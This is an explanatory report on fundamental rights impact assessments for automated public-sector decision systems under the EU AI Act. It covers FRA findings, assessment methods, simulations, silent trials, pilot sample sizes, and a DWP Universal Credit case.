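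Few interviewees had considered the rights most specific to their own field. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, but FRA considers it insufficient on its own because people may trust the software too much or be biased themselves. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether the law would treat it as high-risk.

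The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before Article 27 applied or a draft template existed, so they describe the starting point and cannot show whether the new assessments will work. The sample is also too small to estimate how common good practice is. But some interviewees had been subject to the GDPR's wider duty for years, which suggests that people do not learn how to consider all rights just because the law requires it. Interviewees knew more about discrimination than those in a similar FRA study in 2020, but this had not necessarily led to better assessments.

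There is less evidence from completed assessments. APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority, reports that the Catalan model was tried on five real systems. According to AZOP, people with suitable experience could finish the first round in two or three three-hour meetings, less than the 10 to 12 hours researchers needed for a hazard analysis of one stage of an image generator. This shows that the method is practical, but the people who ran the trials had also developed the model, and nobody has reported whether the assessments predicted later harms.

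In October 2026, APDCAT released free software that takes users through the same process. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) outlines six steps, from describing the system to recalculating the risk after safeguards. The software keeps all data on the user's computer and produces a report. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters, so the report will omit any harm the team does not think of.

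Public cases in which a formal assessment stopped an automated decision system are hard to find. Amsterdam's Smart Check passed its reviews on paper, and the city abandoned it only after the live pilot. After a fairness assessment, DWP promised to retrain its model but kept using it in the meantime.

A clearer example of an assessment leading to change comes from outside automated decisions. In 2018, a data protection assessment for the Dutch justice ministry showed that Microsoft Office was sending the company data about its users without properly informing them. Microsoft changed the software and its contract with the government the following year. The ministry had leverage because it was negotiating for a very large customer, whereas a person applying for welfare cannot switch to another provider.

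Successful assessments may be less visible than failed ones. An agency that drops an idea early has little reason to announce it, and the AI Act does not require organisations to publish their assessment results in full. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that assessments never stop a system. Agencies could improve the evidence by publishing a short notice whenever they abandon or substantially change a system after an assessment.

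### Who checks the answers

In all four methods, the organisation that wants the system does most of the assessment. FRA concludes that such self-assessments work only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. Some data protection authorities already struggle with their workload, and the AI Act gives several of them new duties. Sending the results to an authority makes little difference if it has no time to read them.

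Leaving the first assessment to the organisation has practical advantages. Its staff know how they will use the system, and an outside assessor would have to rely on them for much of the information. An organisation that learns of a problem early can also fix it cheaply. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand the documents when they need them and, in some cases, ask for technical tests. These powers could deter careless answers if the bodies use them.

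Involving other people helps only if they can influence the decisions. The Government of the Netherlands (2022) published a four-part assessment tool for structuring discussion and decisions about algorithms. It lists legal advisers and project leaders as participants in all four parts, but interest groups and citizen panels in only one. If applicants join after officials have settled the purpose and the data, they can suggest improvements to the system but will find it hard to question whether the city needs it.

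Critics also fear that assessments will become box-ticking exercises. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, describes the temptation to use a simple checklist as strong and dangerous. CECU wants assessments to produce debate. The Commission's template could encourage either box-ticking or debate, since a standard form helps inexperienced staff remember the right questions but also makes it easy to copy last year's answers.

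Mantelero said in an interview with APDCAT that most impact assessment templates contain too many questions. Long forms are common. The Spanish data protection authority's guide, *Risk Management and Impact Assessment in the Processing of Personal Data* (AEPD, 2021), is 160 pages long. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from DPD en xarxa, a network of Catalan data protection officers, has 40 pages on data protection and only five on fundamental rights. A short form leaves more time for discussion, but it also depends more on the team's knowledge, and FRA found that many people lack that knowledge. For them, a short form with worked examples from their own field would probably be more useful than a long checklist or a blank page.

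### What counts as an impact

A thorough and honest assessment can still leave out what matters to the people affected. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that institutions decide what counts as an impact. A harm is something a person experiences, such as the fear of losing a home. An impact is what an institution has agreed to measure so that it can hold someone responsible, such as the number of days a payment is late. Impacts can differ from harms, just as a model's target variable can differ from the outcome its owner cares about.

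Institutions tend to assess the impacts that their experts know how to measure. The invented city records payment dates, so it can report delays. It has no record of what a home visit was like for the person whose cupboards an investigator opened. If the city assessed only delays and then shortened them, its assessment would show an improvement even if home visits had become more frequent.

Metcalf and colleagues think organisations should keep measuring impacts, because it is hard to hold anyone to account without an agreed measure, but they want the people who suffer the harms to help decide what counts. In the invented city, applicants might ask for a count of the home visits that find nothing wrong. The law can also list too few impacts. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that the use of AI may affect rights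 beyond the 23 that the AI Act identifies.

A rating of "low" risk also does not establish whether an organisation has violated a person's right, which is what courts decide. If the invented city refused one applicant's claim without giving any reasons, it would have violated that person's right to good administration, even if this happened to only one applicant in 10,000. The city can use the ratings to decide which problems to address first, but it must still check separately whether each use of the tool is lawful. The Hague court's questions about necessity and proportionality in the SyRI case concerned lawfulness.

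### The power to say no

An assessment has little effect if the organisation can record a serious harm and carry on. Article 27 does not require an organisation to abandon a system with a high risk, or to wait for permission after submitting the results. CECU calls for assessments that can halt a deployment and for authorities that act when organisations do not comply. HUDERIA, which is voluntary, includes the option of not using a system. Of the four methods, only the data protection assessment leads directly to an authority that can forbid the processing, and only if the organisation admits that a high risk remains or the authority investigates.

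Laws on discrimination and data processing apply whatever an impact assessment concludes, and a court can strike down a whole scheme, as the court in The Hague did with SyRI. A written assessment can help such a case by showing what the organisation knew. But courts usually act after people have suffered harm, and Robodebt continued for years after lawyers had put their doubts in writing.

A city can limit its own discretion by publishing a rule before it knows the ratings. The rule could bar the city from launching the tool if the severity for any right is still very high after safeguards, unless the elected council votes to go ahead and gives its reasons. In the earlier example, the risk of lasting damage to an applicant's health would have stopped the launch until the city agreed to pay part of the benefit during investigations. Managers might respond by rating the severity as high instead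 of very high, so someone outside the project should check any rating just below the limit.

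## Simulations, silent trials and pilots

The ratings in an impact assessment cover harms that have not yet happened. Before fully launching a system, an agency can check some of those ratings by simulating the people the system will affect, running it on real cases without acting on the results, or using it on a limited number of people. Tests closer to real use can reveal more, but they can also hurt more people.

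### Simulated lenders and borrowers

ML-fairness-gym is a Google tool for simulating decisions that an organisation makes again and again. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used it in a 2020 paper, *Fairness Is Not Static*. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, explains how it models a bank and two groups of borrowers who start with different credit scores:

1. An applicant arrives, and the bank sees their score and group.
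2. The bank lends if the score is above its threshold, which can differ between the groups.
3. The simulation decides at random whether the borrower repays. People with higher scores are more likely to.
4. Repaying raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. The borrower may apply again later with the new score.

This simulation ran for many rounds of loans, while the earlier model by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues stopped after one. It compared a bank that maximised profit with one that also had to approve an equal share of creditworthy applicants in each group. The second bank lent far more to the disadvantaged group, sometimes by lowering its threshold, but the gap in credit scores between the groups widened. Whether the disadvantaged group was better off depends on whether loans or scores matter more, which a simulation cannot determine.

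The simulation also showed that a rule can be met in every period but still be broken overall. In this invented example, a bank approves equal shares of creditworthy applicants each year.

| Creditworthy applicants approved | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

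Most of group 2 applied in the year when the bank was strict. An auditor who checked each year separately would find no difference between the groups.

Results like these depend on how the simulated people behave. In Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues' *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, applicants can give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to others. In Palit, Das and colleagues' *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a group's application rate also responds to the bank's past decisions. When the bank had to treat creditworthy applicants equally, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it instead had to narrow the gap in average wealth between the groups, it served nearly everyone and earned two thirds of the maximum profit.

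The second policy looks good partly because borrowers in Eutopia keep the same wealth when they default, so a loan can help them but never hurt them. A loan to a borrower with a 40% chance of repaying raises their expected wealth in Eutopia. But if repaying adds 50 points to a credit score and defaulting takes away 100, the same loan lowers their expected score by 40 points. A different assumption about default can therefore lead two simulations to opposite policies.

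*FairSense* (2025) acknowledges that a simulation is only as valid as its model of the environment, and examines how long-term fairness changes under many different settings. Testing many settings is probably the best use of simulation for the invented city. If the results are nearly the same whether 2% or 20% of wrongly flagged applicants give up, the city doesn't need to know the exact figure. Otherwise, it should measure that figure in a pilot.

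### Running the tool without using it

In a silent trial, the city runs its tool on real applications as they arrive but hides the scores from the officials who decide. The tool has only the information available at that moment, so records added later cannot improve its results. The first Epic Sepsis Model seems to have benefited from such later records when it was tested on whole hospital stays. Staff can also compare the tool's inputs with the original files, which might have caught the faulty data import behind Michigan's false fraud findings.

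A silent trial can also reveal drift, a change over time in the data or in how the data relate to the outcome. Suppose the tool flags 10% of applications for six weeks, then 16% after the city redesigns its form and many people overlook a question. The city can see the jump immediately and compare how often the tool flags each group, both without knowing which applicants made mistakes.

Measuring wrong flags is harder because someone has to check the flagged applications, and a full investigation would burden applicants for the sake of the trial. City staff could recheck the files instead, as in Amsterdam's first test, but a file may lack facts that only the applicant can supply.

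Missed cases are even harder to count. The tool leaves 9,000 of the city's applications unflagged, and 200 of those need checking. A random sample of 300 unflagged applications would include about seven that need checking, which is enough for only a rough estimate.

A silent trial cannot show how officials will respond to a flag or how applicants will respond to a letter. A silent run of Robodebt could have exposed false debts if officers had checked the calculated debts against payslips, but it could not have shown how many letters would go unanswered.

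Silent trials can raise their own ethical problems. If a hospital's hidden model correctly warns of sepsis that doctors have missed, anyone who sees the warning has a strong reason to act on it. The hospital should decide beforehand who may see the output and when they must alert the doctors. The welfare trial also intrudes on people's privacy, because the tool still reads their bank records.

### Showing the score to some judges

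A randomised trial can measure what changes when officials see a score. Raji and colleagues cite research by Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and others as an example that tracks the effect on both decisions and outcomes. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime and recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

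In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which chance determined whether the judge received an algorithm's risk assessment. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but the researchers considered this evidence only suggestive.

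Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* to test whether the assessment made decisions more accurate. Nobody can see how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released without it. But random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so about the same number in each would have behaved well if released without cash bail. The following invented figures show how this helps.

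| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released without bail, behaved well | 600 | 620 |
| Released without bail, committed an offence or missed court | 150 | 160 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 220 |

If N is the number of people who would have behaved well, the judge demanded bail unnecessarily from N − 600 people without the score and from N − 620 with it. We do not know N, but the score prevented 20 unnecessary demands whatever N is. It also led to ten more releases that went wrong, so the total number of mistakes fell by ten.

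In the real trial, the assessment did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. The 2018 study, by contrast, estimated that algorithmic bail decisions could cut the jail population by 42%. The studies used different algorithms in different places, and the 2018 study relied on past records, so neither settles whether algorithms in general produce better decisions than people do.

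Liu and colleagues mention the trial in which caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended programmes for jobseekers. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner ran it in Swiss employment offices and described it in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009). They gave a random half of the caseworkers access to the software and left all of them free to choose programmes. If they had randomised jobseekers instead, a caseworker could have applied what they learned from the software's advice on one client to another in the comparison group. The trial showed that offering advice was not enough to change caseworkers' choices, but it could not show how well the advice would have worked if they had followed it.

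Random assignment can also hide a harm that spreads to both halves of a trial. Suppose the invented city uses its tool for half its applicants, but the same investigators handle everyone. If the extra flags create a backlog, the average wait might rise from 10 to 25 days in both halves. Comparing the halves would then show no effect on waiting. The city would also need to compare both halves with earlier months, or test the tool in separate offices.

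### How many people a pilot needs

The city's tool wrongly flags 5% of applicants overall. Suppose the rate is 4% in one group and 6% in another, so that people in the second group are one and a half times as likely to face a needless investigation. The number of people a pilot needs in each group to detect this is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no difference, the test would wrongly show one in 5% of cases. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. With rates of 0.04 and 0.06, the formula gives about 1,860 people in each group.

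Many pilots are much smaller. With 200 people in each group, the chance of detecting this difference is about 15%. If both groups in the pilot had a rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +4 percentage points. A manager could therefore correctly report that the pilot "found no bias" even if the tool is biased.

Larger differences are much easier to find. For rates of 4% and 12%, about 180 people in each group are enough.

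The size of the smallest group usually determines how long a pilot must run. The city needs about 1,150 people from the group with the 6% rate. If that group makes up 5% of applicants, the pilot would have to include about 23,000 applicants, more than twice the 10,000 in the example. The city could reach 1,150 sooner by including a larger share of the group in the pilot, but this would also expose more of its members to a tool that may treat them worse.

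Assigning the tool to officials instead of applicants requires a larger sample, because one official tends to treat similar cases alike. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per official and ρ measures how similar those cases' outcomes are. With 50 cases per official and a ρ of only 0.02, the required sample nearly doubles.

### A pilot plan for the invented city

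The city could randomly divide applications between its tool and its existing random checks. Before starting the pilot, the city should publish what it will measure and what would make it pause the pilot. Otherwise managers could choose the most flattering measures after seeing the results.

| Side effect | What the city measures | When it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Days each applicant waits for a payment | Anyone waits more than 14 days without a part payment |
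| Wrong decisions | Decisions that an outside reviewer finds wrong | Six or more in a batch of 50 |
| Unequal treatment | Wrong flags in each group, with confidence intervals | The interval shows a higher rate in one group |
| People giving up | Applications that people start but do not finish | The share is clearly higher with the tool |
| Lost privacy | Bank records that investigators open, and their reasons | Investigators open any without a recorded reason |

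The city has to follow everyone it assigned to the tool, including those who gave up. If it looked only at completed applications, a tool that drove away people with complicated lives would seem to make the process faster.

Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong under the existing process. If the tool leaves that rate unchanged, the stopping rule for wrong decisions has about a 4% chance of triggering a false alarm in a batch of 50. If the tool raises the rate to 20%, the rule detects the increase about 95% of the time. If the rate rises to 10%, the rule detects the increase in a single batch only 38% of the time, so the reviewer needs to keep checking.

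More batches also mean more false alarms. Over ten batches, the chance of at least one is about 32%. A researcher trying to prove that a drug works would find that unacceptable, but the city can reasonably accept more false alarms to catch harm sooner, because a false alarm delays the city by a few weeks, while a missed problem leaves people with wrong decisions. Someone outside the project should have the power to pause it, as independent monitoring committees do in many medical trials.

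Redress also has to be ready on the first day. Each letter could give the phone number of an official who can release a payment immediately, and the city could set aside money for costs such as late rent charges. The city should also record which version of the tool handled each application. If it later finds a fault, it can reopen every case the fault may have affected, without waiting for each person to appeal.

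### Testing on people who cannot refuse

A person who needs welfare can avoid a pilot only by going without the money. Letting everyone opt out of the tool would be an imperfect solution, because people with something to hide would have the strongest reason to opt out, so the city would learn little about how well the tool finds incorrect claims.

Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, treat the choice of a test as a balance:

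value of a test = expected information − Σⱼ wⱼ × expected harmⱼ − expected cost

Each j is a kind of harm caused by the test itself, such as a loss of privacy, and wⱼ is its weight. The formula helps compare tests. For instance, if a silent trial would reveal a fault, a live pilot adds harm without adding much information. But the evaluating team chooses the weights for harms that applicants suffer.

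Gupta and colleagues also point out that an average may not show who is harmed. Delaying 1,000 people by one day and delaying ten people by 100 days both add up to 1,000 days, but only the second is likely to cause someone to lose their home. This is a reason to limit what a pilot may do to any one person, as the 14-day rule does.

Leaving vulnerable people out of a pilot protects them during the pilot, but a full launch would then expose them to a system that nobody has tested on people like them. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar problem with medical AI, where an analysis of 130 devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that 93 had not been assessed at more than one site. The city could leave people at serious risk out of both the pilot and the launch until it has run a smaller test that includes them and gives them extra support.

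Live testing can be justified because the alternative is often to launch the system for everyone, which exposes more people and leaves no comparison group. Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the new process is better than the old one, and much harder when the evaluators already expect harm. Palit and colleagues simulate lending rules they expect to fail because, they argue, testing those rules on real borrowers would be unethical and would conflict with fair-lending regulations. An unlawful method is still unlawful in a pilot, so the government needed to answer the lawyers' doubts about Robodebt before trying it on anyone.

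### The UK's live test

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing a model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The National Audit Office found that by March 2025 about 6,000 staff were carrying out these reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, and had reviewed 1.15 million claims. Judged by savings, the programme did better than DWP had expected, saving an estimated £581 million, 11% more than forecast. But only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were found to be incorrect, against an expected 24%, which means that about four in five were reviewed and not found to be incorrect.

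A better way of choosing claims could therefore help claimants as well as taxpayers. If 20% of reviewed claims are incorrect, finding 20,000 incorrect claims takes 100,000 reviews. At 30%, it would take about 67,000, sparing about 33,000 people a review. Claimants would benefit only if DWP carried out fewer reviews, but it may instead keep its staff equally busy, since it expects the programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

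The test also needs a comparison group to separate the model's effect from that of DWP's other work against fraud. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, DWP credited its wider improvements in controls with preventing far more fraud than its older model for advances. That model's direct savings came from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected over three years.

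DWP has given Parliament little information about how its models treat different groups. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as sex or race. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave no rates, and it does not rule out a model choosing claims for staff to review first. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, had already called for departments to be open about their use of machine learning.

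DWP does have experience of running pilots. The National Audit Office found in *DWP's approach to innovation*, published the same month, that the department adjusts its approach to the level of risk and refines new ideas in trials before expanding them, but should apply good practice more consistently.

For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants about what it was like to go through a review. Interviews can identify burdens that DWP should measure, but 22 are too few to estimate how common each burden is.

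One measure is how often DWP reviews the same person. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose GP had warned DWP that she was a suicide risk. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it began a second one less than three months after the first. It apologised, restarted that review the following March, and opened another in November, again within six months of the last. An independent examiner upheld two of her complaints and recommended payments of £250 and £100. DWP then told her it would not review her again.

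The report does not connect her case to the AI model. But a model can make repeated reviews more likely, because someone who gets a high score will keep getting one while their data stay the same. A pilot that followed each claimant through only one review would not detect this. DWP would need to follow claimants for a year or more, and have the software block any new review that comes too soon.
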